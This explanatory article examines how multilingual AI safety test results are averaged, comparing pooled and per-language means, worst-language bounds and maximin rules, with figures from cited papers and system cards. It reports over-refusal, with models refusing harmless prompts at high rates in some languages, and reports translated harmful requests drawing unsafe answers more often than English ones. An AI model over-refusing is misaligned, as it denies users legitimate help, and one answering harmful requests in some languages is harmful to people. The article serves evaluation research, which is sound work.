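# How to summarise AI safety across languages: averages, worst cases and inequality-aware scores

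## What is a multilingual safety score?

A multilingual safety score is a number that summarises how often a language model gives harmful answers when people write to it in different languages. Developers train these models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, like instructions for making a weapon or help finding a stranger's home address. Most of that training uses English, so a request that a model refuses in English may succeed in Bengali or Swahili. Testers therefore run the same test in many languages, and they often publish the result as one average.

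### From harmful requests to a rate per language

A test starts from a list of harmful requests, or prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with public bodies from eight other jurisdictions. The English list held 699 prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking (talking a model out of its rules), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. People and software translated the prompts into nine more languages, including French and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. The institutes then sent the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two older models whose files anyone can download.

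A judge, who may be a person or another language model, decides which answers are harmful. The institutes used both kinds of judge and kept the human label where the two disagreed. Averaged over languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and some prompts were harmless, so these percentages do not measure safety alone.

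A simpler measure is the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests in one language that the model answers harmfully. Lower is better. Many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. The safe-response rate is one minus this rate, so higher is better.

This fraction depends on how the testers wrote the prompts. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined three kinds of material in 12 languages: text that native speakers had posted online, translations from English, and "transcreated" prompts, which keep the harmful intent but change names, laws and idioms to suit the place. In samples of plain machine translation, they found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. Their revision process cut those figures to 12% and 3%. Error rates as high as those in the machine translations could easily distort a safety test,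 since a model may fail to help with a harmful request only because the translation garbled it.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tried a more controlled method in 60 languages. They cut the harmful phrase out of an English request, translated the rest, and filled the gap with either a generic harmful term or a local one, such as the name of an extremist group from the region. The two versions led to harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours elicited by either version were elicited by both. Two sets of prompts can therefore produce similar rates of harmful answers while exposing largely different failures.

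The labels matter too. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), the judge sorts answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. Suppose that a model gets 100 harmful requests in some language and gives 10 unsafe answers, 70 safe ones and 20 that are gibberish. Its unsafe-response rate is 10% if the gibberish stays in the denominator and 12.5% if the tester drops it. Gibberish is not evenly spread, either: Vij and colleagues saw more of it in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. (Judges also make mistakes, and more of them in some languages than in others, which complicates any comparison between languages.)

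### The companion test on harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an unsafe-response rate of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also need prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses to answer. Such tests began in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces their growth from XSTest, with 250 manually written prompts, to OR-Bench, with 80,000, and describes over-refusal in mid-resource European languages as still underexplored.

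Neuwinger and colleagues show why the second number is necessary. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one, made by putting an innocent term in the same template. On translated harmful requests from one of their two test sets, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both had an unsafe-response rate of 0.4%. On the harmless versions, GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. These figures probably overstate how often the models refuse harmless requests, because human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time. But both models faced the same prompts, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

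The balance between the two errors can also vary between languages. Ning and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did better on their safety measure in Arabic and Thai than in English, but was highly oversensitive to harmless prompts in both. Some of its apparent safety may have been reluctance to answer. Conversely, a model might look less safe in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training, because it follows instructions badly and refuses less of everything. For that reason, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately, in 23 languages.

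So a complete result has two rates for each language. Any point about averaging the first rate across languages also applies to the second.

### Two ways to take the mean

Number the languages from 1 to $L$. In language $i$ the tester sends $n_i$ harmful requests, and the model's unsafe-response rate is $r_i$. The pooled mean treats all requests as one big test:

$$\text{pooled mean} = \frac{n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + \dots + n_L r_L}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_L}$$

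The per-language mean first works out each language's rate and then averages the rates:

$$\text{per-language mean} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_L}{L}$$

The two means are equal when every language has the same number of prompts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 75 prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between 5 and 8 in each of the other languages, for a total of 35. Both means are 7.8% across all six languages and 9.3% without English.

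The pooled mean and the per-language mean can differ widely when languages have unequal numbers of prompts. If a test has 900 prompts in English, of which 9 (1%) draw harmful answers, and 100 in Swahili, of which 21 (21%) do, the pooled mean is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, and the per-language mean is 11%. If the tester adds 9,000 more English prompts and the English rate stays at 1%, the pooled mean falls to 1.2%, although the model has not changed.

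Unequal numbers are common, because translation costs money and some languages get only part of a test. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues report, the Cantonese set covered privacy and intellectual property but contained none of the jailbreak prompts, which models handled worst. The organisers allowed for this by leaving some partly translated languages out of their headline figures. That avoids one distortion, but the average no longer covers every language in the test.

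A published average does not always make clear which scores it covers. Ning and colleagues report each model's vulnerability scores (lower is better) for 12 languages in one table and for five domains of harm in another. They state that the overall averages of the two tables are the same. This is true for GPT-4o, whose scores average 21.2 in both tables. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the five domain scores average 11.98, which matches the published overall average, but the 12 language scores average about 15.5. The paper does not explain the difference. Claude ranks first either way, but a gap of about 3.5 points could reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

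### Three invented models

Models A, B and C below, and their unsafe-response rates in ten languages, are invented to show how the summaries are calculated. In this example, each language has the same number of prompts, so the two means are equal. The rates are exact, with no error from chance or faulty judging, and the three models refuse harmless requests equally often.

| Language | Model A | Model B | Model C |
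|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 6 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 7 | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 8 | 1% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 9 | 1% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 10 | 21% | 3.5% | 7% |
| **Per-language mean** | **3.0%** | **3.5%** | **2.8%** |

C is the safest model by the mean, followed by A and then B. If each model received 1,000 harmful requests in each language, C would give 280 harmful answers, A 300 and B 350. The mean is a sufficient summary if only the number of harmful answers in such a test matters.

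But 210 of A's 300 harmful answers are in language 10, where A fails six times as often as B. Someone who cares about the speakers of that language, or who expects attackers to find it, may think B is safer than A. Someone else may reply that B is worse than A in nine of the ten languages. They disagree about how much a failure in one language should count against failures in others, and any rule that turns ten rates into one number implies an answer. In the mean, for example, one more percentage point of unsafe responses in each of nine languages counts the same as nine more points in a single language.

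A brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises testers to report results by language and not to collapse them into a single score (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). That is good advice for a report, but a developer who can release only one of the three models still has to rank them.

### Conditions on a good summary

Welfare economists have long faced the same problem with people instead of languages. Each policy leaves some people better off than others, and economists want to rank the lists of well-being levels that different policies produce. A rule for ranking these lists is called a social welfare function. Adler stresses in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024) that the choice between these rules is an ethical one. The simplest is the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's well-being. When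 the number of people is fixed, it gives the same ranking as the mean.

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues brought this approach to machine learning. They ask which system someone would choose without knowing which of the people it affects they will be. In the invented example, a person who might speak any of the ten languages and cares only about the average risk would choose C. A more cautious person might choose B, to be sure of never facing a 7% risk.

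Their paper also shows why measuring inequality is not enough. Suppose one system gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A pure measure of equality ranks the first system higher, although the second gives four people more and the fifth only 0.02 less. Such a measure would also give a perfect score to a model with an unsafe-response rate of 50% in every language.

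Economists narrow the field by stating conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Three of them carry over to unsafe-response rates.

1. **Improvement.** If the rate falls in at least one language and rises in none, the new list is better. Economists call this the Pareto condition.
2. **Anonymity.** The names of the languages do not matter. If two languages swap rates, the list is exactly as good as before.
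3. **The transfer principle.** Take two languages with different rates, lower the higher rate by some amount and raise the lower one by the same amount, so that the difference between them shrinks. The new list is not worse. This condition goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, and many authors, Adler among them, hold the stronger version, in which the new list is better.

Economists usually write these rules for good things, such as income, so applying them to harms takes some care. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) also covers "malfare", which adds up harms. For malfare, the transfer principle is reversed, so evening out the harms must not raise the total score. Whether one scores safe or unsafe responses doesn't matter for the mean, because the average safe-response rate is 100% minus the average unsafe-response rate. It does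 matter for some other rules, including Atkinson's formula, which gives extra weight to the worse-off.

The per-language mean fully meets the first two conditions but meets the third only in its weak form. If ten points of model A's failure rate move from language 10 to language 9, both languages stand at 11% and the mean is still 3.0%. The mean is also 3.0% if the failures are spread evenly, with 3% in every language. Adler says that under the utilitarian sum, too, such a transfer makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Anyone who thinks 3% everywhere is better than 1% in nine languages and 21% in the tenth needs a different summary.

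The pooled mean does worse because it breaks anonymity when languages have unequal numbers of prompts. In the earlier case of 900 English and 100 Swahili prompts, if the two languages swap rates, so that English has 21% and Swahili 1%, the pooled mean rises from 3% to 19%.

Anonymity is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* derives it from impartiality between individuals, but languages are not individuals. Treating Icelandic and Hindi alike gives each Icelandic speaker far more weight than each Hindi speaker, which is why some would rather weight languages by number of speakers.

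Every summary that meets all three conditions, even with the transfer principle in its weak form, ranks model C above model A. In model A, languages 8, 9 and 10 have rates of 1%, 1% and 21%. Spreading these rates evenly gives about 7.7% in each language, and by the transfer principle the resulting list is no worse than model A's. Lowering all three rates to 7% then gives model C, which is a real improvement by the first condition.

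The three conditions do not settle whether C is better than B. Going from C to B raises the rate by 2.5 points in seven languages and lowers it by 3.5 points in three. B is worse than C by the mean, but a rule that gives more weight to the worst-served languages can rank B above C and still meet all three conditions.

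## What do published averages show, and what can they hide?

The invented models A, B and C each come with all ten rates, but real test results are often published as a single average, and readers cannot recover the separate rates from it. This hardly matters when the average is so good that no language can have a bad rate, but other averages can hide a very bad result in one language.

### One score for seven languages

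AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards around it. Anthropic tested it with harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It then calculated the share of responses that did not help with the harm, a safe-response rate that it calls the harmless response rate.

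The overall rate of safe responses was 94.67% through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site. On claude.ai the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance. Unsafe responses were about eleven times as common without those instructions (5.33% compared with 0.47%). Anthropic ran both tests without some of the safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring. In the same seven languages, the model refused 0% of harmless requests through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai.

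All four figures are averages over the seven languages, and the card has no table of results by language. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on the API test, and Anthropic explains that most of the difference came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, which the company's deliberately strict grading counted as a failure. Readers still can't tell whether the model was weak in a particular language, such as Hindi or Korean.

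The card reports knowledge scores in the same way. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a 42-language version of a standard knowledge test, and 93.0% on a second test that covers English and ten Indian languages.

### How bad could the worst language be?

An average does put a limit on the worst result. Suppose that a test covers $L$ languages with the same number of prompts in each, and that the mean unsafe-response rate is $m$. The separate rates must then add up to $L \times m$. Since no rate can fall below zero, the worst one is largest when all the others are exactly zero. It also cannot be better than the mean or exceed 100%:

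$$m \;\le\; r_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \min(100\%,\; L \times m)$$

For Fable 5.1 on the API, $m$ is 5.33% and $L$ is 7, so the upper limit is 37.3%. The average harmless response rate of 94.67% could therefore come from rates of 100% in six languages and about 62.7% in the seventh, or from 94.67% in every language. The 62.7% is only the lowest rate that the published average allows, and is not evidence that the model did so badly in any language.

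The seven languages' unsafe-response rates add up to 37.3 percentage points, so at most three languages can have a rate of 10% or more. If two languages accounted for all the failures equally, each would have a rate of 18.7%.

When the average is very good, no single language can have done much worse. On claude.ai, the highest possible failure rate for any language is seven times the average of 0.47%, or 3.3%, so no language can have scored below 96.7%. For harmful requests about child safety, Anthropic reports an average of 99.90% on the API, so every language scored at least 99.3%. An average over-refusal rate of 0% means 0% in each language, apart from rounding. These limits apply only to the prompts tested, and a different sample would give somewhat different results by chance.

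Adding languages has the opposite effect. A test in 42 languages covers far more people than a test in seven, but its average reveals less about any one language. On the 42-language knowledge test, Fable 5.1 got 6.0% of the answers wrong on average, so its error rates across all the languages add up to 252%. Because that total is more than 100%, the average alone does not rule out a language in which every answer was wrong.

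The invented models show that the worst rate can be far below the limit set by the mean. Model A's mean of 3.0% over ten languages limits its worst rate to 30%, and the actual worst rate is 21%. Model C has a similar limit, 28%, because its mean is 2.8%, but its worst rate is 7%.

The limit is even weaker for a language with less than an equal share of the prompts. If a language makes up a share $w$ of all the prompts, its unsafe-response rate can be as high as $m/w$, up to 100%. With a pooled mean of 5.33%, the model could have responded unsafely to every prompt in a language that made up 5% of the total. An average is therefore much easier to interpret if the developer also publishes the number of prompts in each language.

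### An earlier card with results by language

In February 2026, Anthropic published separate results for the same seven languages in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also covers four other Claude models. For each of the five models, the plain average of the seven rates is within about 0.01 points of the published overall rate, as one would expect if each language had the same number of prompts.

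We can use these tables to compare actual results with the theoretical limit. The last column below is the worst language's unsafe-response rate divided by the overall rate. With seven languages, this ratio can be at most 7.

| Model | Overall unsafe-response rate | Worst language | Rate in that language | Worst ÷ overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62% | Russian | 0.90% | 1.5 |
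| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | English | 0.90% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.32% | English | 0.52% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.38% | Korean | 1.67% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.11% | Korean | 2.98% | 1.4 |

For the earlier models, the worst language's unsafe-response rate was 1.2 to 2.4 times the overall rate, and for two of them that language was English. If Fable 5.1's failures on the API were spread similarly, its worst language would have a rate of roughly 6% to 13%. That is more plausible than 37%, but it is still a guess, because the earlier models failed much less often and Anthropic changes its tests between releases.

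None of the seven languages is among those the February card classes as low-resource, which include Igbo, Yoruba, Somali and Nepali. A small spread in scores among Arabic, French and Korean is weak evidence about any of these low-resource languages.

Anthropic described the variation between languages for Sonnet 4.6 as negligible. This is fair for harmful requests, where the rates range only from 0.20% to 0.90%, but the results on harmless requests vary more in relative terms. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.94% of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.21% in English. It also gave the fewest unsafe responses in Hindi. Opus 4.6 had the same combination in Arabic, with its best result on harmful requests and its highest over-refusal rate, 1.08%. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Arabic and Thai, some of this apparent safety may be reluctance to answer, a pattern not visible in the two overall rates.

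For some tests in the February card, Anthropic wrote harder prompts because models were scoring close to 100% on the standard ones. It ran these harder tests only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.08% of the standard harmless requests, which were in seven languages, and 8.50% of the harder ones. A near-perfect multilingual average can therefore reflect easy prompts, and there is no multilingual average for the harder ones.

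The February card also gives the Global MMLU results for individual languages, where the differences are much larger. Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.9% of questions correctly in English and 76.7% in Igbo, a gap of 16.2 points, while its average gap to English was 4.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro both averaged 90.1% over all 42 languages, but Opus 4.6 scored higher in English (93.9% to 93.1%) and lower in Igbo (80.8% to 85.3%).

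An average can also rise while the scores for some languages fall. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the overall score rose from 87.9% to 88.7% and Yoruba gained about seven points, but Igbo fell from 77.9% to 76.7%. These scores measure knowledge, so they do not show how safe a model is in Igbo, but they do show that models with equal or rising averages can differ in ways that matter to speakers of a particular language. The September card gives only the average for Fable 5.1, so it does not show how far Igbo has caught up.

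### What happens when English is part of the average

Many papers compare a model's score in English with its score over all languages. Because the second score includes English, the comparison makes the gap between English and the other languages look smaller than it is.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), for example, is a safety test built from laws and government policies, with 335 categories of risk. The evaluation used two prompts per category, one plain and one with an added appeal to authority. Each prompt appeared in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, giving 2,680 prompts in total, 670 of them in English. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so higher scores are safer.

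Of the 14 models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and over all four languages. Filters blocked every prompt before it reached these two models, so their scores give no information about how the models themselves respond in any language. The evaluation did not measure how many harmless requests the filters would block. The other 12 models scored on average 0.03 lower over all four languages than in English.

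English supplies a quarter of the prompts in the overall score. If $E$ is the score in English and $N$ the average score in the other three languages, the overall score $T$ is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{4}E + \tfrac{3}{4}N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{4T - E}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E - N = \tfrac{4}{3}(E - T).$$

The gap between English and the other languages is therefore a third larger than the published difference. The table applies the formula to five of the models.

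| Model | English | All four languages | Published difference | Implied score outside English | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.12 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.03 | 0.53 | +0.04 |

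The correction is small for most models, and raises the average drop from 0.03 to about 0.04. But it would grow quickly if more of the prompts were in English. The published difference would be half the true gap if half the prompts were in English, and a tenth of it if nine tenths were, as in the earlier example of 900 English and 100 Swahili prompts.

Without English, the score is still an average over three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.49 could mean 0.49 in each of Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, or 0.65 in two of them and 0.17 in the third. The average drop across models also combines models that did worse outside English with three that did slightly better. *AIR-BENCH Live* describes the effect as modest and uneven, and the unevenness matters more to someone choosing a single model.

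Other tests have found larger differences. Neuwinger and colleagues report that translated harmful requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models, which anyone can download. The concern dates from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach, cited by Ning and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 refused less reliably in low-resource languages.

### Similar averages, different spreads

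Safety may vary among South Asian languages because some have far more online text than others. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. The researchers sent the 6,000 translated prompts to ten models, and GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, so the share of all responses labelled unsafe does not measure how often the models responded unsafely to harmful prompts.

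Across all models and languages, 50.5% of the responses were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. The table shows four of the ten models. Its last column is the standard deviation of each model's share of safe responses across the 12 languages, which measures how far a typical language is from the model's average.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Spread of the safe share between languages |
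|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 7 points |
| Cohere Command A | 59.2% | 12.9% | 14 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 5.5 points |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 4.6% | 49.5% | 4 points |

Command A and GPT-4o Mini had almost the same average share of safe responses, but Command A's results varied about two and a half times as much from language to language. A buyer who saw only the averages, 59% and 58%, would not know this. The spread between languages is not a good summary on its own either. Qwen 1.5 had the smallest spread of all ten models because it did badly in every language.

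The figure from *IndicSafe* that readers will probably remember is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. This sounds worse than it is, partly because all 12 labels must match, which is hard even for a fairly consistent model. Suppose that a model gets its usual label for a prompt 84% of the time in each language, and that the languages vary independently. All 12 labels would then match for only about 12% of prompts, since $0.84^{12} \approx 0.12$. In a separate table of consistency by model, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report figures between 58% and 85%.

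Second, some disagreements between labels have little to do with safety. GPT-4o, the judge, was allowed to label an appropriate refusal as safe, but it also had a separate label for refusals. If a model politely declines the same harmful request in Hindi and in Tamil, the judge might label one response safe and the other a refusal, and the prompt would count as inconsistent. The size of the spread is also somewhat uncertain. The abstract reports variation of more than 17% in the share of responses labelled safe, but the highest figure in the table for individual models is 14.

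Even with these reservations, the results for single languages show failures that an average would hide. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri say that models refused 4% to 9% of the harmless prompts, yet Mistral-7B, a small older model, refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali. Qwen 1.5 gave ambiguous responses to 53.8% of all prompts in Odia, compared with 30% across the 12 languages. Developers would choose neither model today, so the figures are better evidence of what an average can hide than of how current models behave.

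### Does the safest model stay the safest?

Averages would be less of a problem if models had the same safety ranking in every language. A buyer could then pick the safest model on average, or even the safest in English, and know it was also the safest in Hungarian.

The results of Ning and colleagues contradict this. They compared nine models on about 45,000 test items. Their vulnerability score (lower is better) averages a measure from multiple-choice questions about recognising harmful content and a measure from unsafe answers to ordinary requests. The table gives three models' scores in six of the 12 languages, followed by each model's mean across all 12.

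| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 5.9 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
| English | 14.0 | 15.6 | 27.6 |
| Chinese | 23.5 | 27.6 | 21.2 |
| Bengali | 24.0 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| Malay | 26.6 | 19.9 | 21.6 |
| Hungarian | 28.3 | 30.5 | 26.7 |
| **Mean of all 12** | **15.5** | **21.2** | **24.4** |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best mean by a wide margin and the best score in eight languages. But Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that came sixth of the nine in English, was best in Chinese, Bengali and Hungarian, and GPT-4o was best in Malay. Claude's mean also doesn't show how unusually widely its scores ranged, from 5.9 in Thai to 28.3 in Hungarian.

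Comparing languages down a column of this table needs care, because not all the prompts are translations of the same originals. The Hungarian prompts may be harder than the Thai ones, for example. Comparing models along a row is safer, because they were all given the same prompts in that language. Some of the leads are so small that they could be due to chance, such as Qwen's 0.6 points over Claude in Bengali. GPT-4o was 12 points better than Qwen in English but more than six points worse in Chinese, a change that is harder to attribute to chance.

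*AIR-BENCH Live* contains a similar reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash came fourth in English among the 12 models whose own behaviour the paper measured, but about tenth on the implied scores for the other three languages.

The ranking of the five Claude models in the February card was more consistent across languages. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 all had lower unsafe-response rates than Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in every one of the seven languages. The order of those top three varied, with Opus 4.6 third in English but first in Arabic, Korean and Russian. They differed by at most a few tenths of a point, and Anthropic published no margins of error for individual languages, so these changes may be due to chance. A stable order is probably more likely here than in a comparison of different developers' models in Malay or Hungarian, because all five models come from one company and all seven languages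 are widely used.

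## Should the worst-served language decide which model is safest?

A simple alternative to the mean is to compare models only by their results in the language where each does worst. Economists call this rule maximin, short for maximising the minimum. The safest model is then the one with the highest minimum safe-response rate or, equivalently, the lowest maximum unsafe-response rate. In the invented example, the highest unsafe-response rates are 21% for model A, 3.5% for B and 7% for C. B therefore ranks safest under maximin, even though it is worse than A in nine of the ten languages and has the highest mean unsafe-response rate of the three.

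### Rawls's difference principle

Maximin owes its place in ethics to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which rules people would agree on for their society in an imagined "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own wealth, talents and place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's principles first protect basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, and then fair equality of opportunity. They also include the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they leave the least advantaged better off than they would be in any alternative economic system. High pay for surgeons is just, for example, if it gives the poorest better care than equal pay would.

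The principle means something different when it is applied to languages. Rawls compared people's life prospects, including their income, wealth and powers. An unsafe-response rate measures one fault of one product, and the people it affects most may be well off in other ways. Maximin would have given priority to English speakers for two of the Claude models in Anthropic's February card.

If a chatbot explains in Swahili how to make a weapon, the people in danger could speak any language, but if it encourages a Swahili speaker to self-harm, the main victim is the user. Fairness between speakers is therefore a good reason to use maximin for self-harm. It is a weak reason for weapons, where it matters more that an attacker can pick the weakest language. Over-refusal is closer to Rawls's subject, because the person who loses out is the one who asked the harmless question.

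### Choosing between two multilingual models

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) applies Rawls's ideas to the choice between models. In its example, a researcher tests two models in 15 languages. The first is better in ten, the second in three, and they tie in two. The researcher could choose a winner by counting the languages each model wins, taking the mean, or using another statistic such as the median.

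In the papers Choudhury and Deshpande examined, researchers usually declared their model better if it was at least as good as the others in every language, and otherwise compared means without saying why. Choudhury and Deshpande point out that using the mean is a utilitarian choice. They think it fits badly with the purpose of multilingual models, which is largely to help languages that have little training data.

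Their examples measure language skills, not safety, and the models date from 2019 and 2020, but they show that judging models by their worst language can change which one ranks first. In one collection of tests, XLM-R had the highest mean score across languages on all nine tasks, but another model, MMTE, had the highest worst-language score on three of them.

| Task | XLM-R, mean | XLM-R, worst language | MMTE, mean | MMTE, worst language |
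|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For parts of speech, choosing MMTE lowers the mean by 0.3 points and raises the worst score by 27 points, which seems a very good trade. For names, it lowers the mean by 7.1 points and raises the worst score by 2.6 points, in a language where neither model is usable. Maximin favours MMTE in both cases because it ignores losses in other languages.

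Maximin is also different from equality, although later work sometimes confuses the two. In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) credit Choudhury and Deshpande with the idea of linguistic fairness but define it as equal performance in every language. They note that a model that answers at random meets this definition.

### How a preference for smaller gaps leads to maximin

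Choudhury and Deshpande derive maximin from more basic conditions, using a theorem that Hammond and Strasnick published separately in 1976. For unsafe-response rates, the conditions are as follows.

1. **Pareto efficiency.** A model that is at least as good in every language is preferable.
2. **Least difference.** Suppose that two models differ only in languages $i$ and $j$. The first has rates $r_i$ and $r_j$, the second has $s_i$ and $s_j$, and $r_j < s_j < s_i < r_i$. The second model is better, because the gap between the two languages is smaller.
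3. **Invariance.** The ranking of two models stays the same if the languages swap places in both lists, or if the same increasing function transforms every rate.
4. **Non-polarization.** The available models form a convex set, which means that for any two models, every weighted average of their lists of rates is also available.

The least difference principle resembles the transfer principle but is far stronger. The transfer principle applies only when one language gains exactly as much as the other loses. The least difference principle sets no limit on the loss, so it prefers rates of 9.9% and 9.8% to rates of 10% and 1%, accepting a deterioration of 8.8 points in one language for an improvement of 0.1 points in the other. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give the same condition the more accurate name "extremist equity".

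Applying this principle repeatedly is enough to rank B above C. Model C has rates of 1% in languages 1 to 7 and 7% in languages 8 to 10. We can lower the rate in language 8 from 7% to 5% and raise the rate in language 1 from 1% to 4%. This narrows the gap between them, so the new list is better. Lowering language 8 again, from 5% to 4.2%, and raising language 2 from 1% to 4% is another improvement. We then do the same with language 9 and languages 3 and 4, and finally lower language 10 in three smaller steps while raising languages 5, 6 and 7 to 4%.

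After seven steps, seven languages have a rate of 4% and three have 4.2%. Each list is supposedly better than the one before, so the last must be better than C. Model B has a lower rate in every language, 3.5%, so by Pareto efficiency it is better still.

The seven steps lower the three highest rates by a total of 8.4 points and raise the other seven by a total of 21. Someone who cares about inequality might accept the first step, which has a gain of two points and a loss of three, but reject the second, which has a gain of 0.8 points and the same loss. That person can reject the least difference principle and still accept the transfer principle.

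D'Aspremont and Gevers combine this condition with Pareto efficiency, anonymity and the requirement that a comparison of two options should not depend on any third option. They show that together these conditions lead to leximin, a refined form of maximin, without convexity or any condition about transforming the rates.

### Are the other assumptions reasonable?

Choudhury and Deshpande defend the invariance condition by saying that a change in testing that affects all scores in a similar way should not change the ranking. Suppose a stricter judge raises unsafe-response rates of 7% to 20% but leaves rates of 1% and 3.5% as they are. C's mean rises from 2.8% to 6.7% and B's stays at 3.5%, so the mean now favours B. Maximin favours B with either judge.

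This stability comes from ignoring the size of differences. A rate of 7% instead of 1% means six more harmful answers per hundred requests, and most people would want to know whether the figure was six or sixty. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider a planner who can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains. Under Pareto efficiency, anonymity and two technical conditions, this planner must either always side with the worse-off of two people in conflict or always side with the better-off. If the planner can compare gains but not levels, similar conditions lead to the utilitarian sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers think it more natural to allow both kinds of comparison, which leaves room for other rules.

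Maximin also depends heavily on whether rates are comparable across languages. If harder prompts in language 1 add five percentage points to every model's rate there, the ranking by mean rate does not change. But B's worst rate becomes 8.5% while C's remains 7%, so the maximin choice changes from B to C.

Convexity is the least realistic assumption. A developer may be choosing among three finished models, none of which has the average of A's and B's rates. Choudhury and Deshpande justify the assumption by imagining that someone picks one of two models at random. The expected rates then lie between those of the two models, but after the draw all users get whichever model was chosen.

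A developer who can run both models could produce the intermediate rates by sending each request to one of them at random, but could do better by sending each language to the model that handles it best. With A and B, this gives rates of 1% in nine languages and 3.5% in the tenth, for a mean of 1.25%. If software can identify the language reliably, the developer doesn't have to choose between A and B.

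### Maximin as caution about weights

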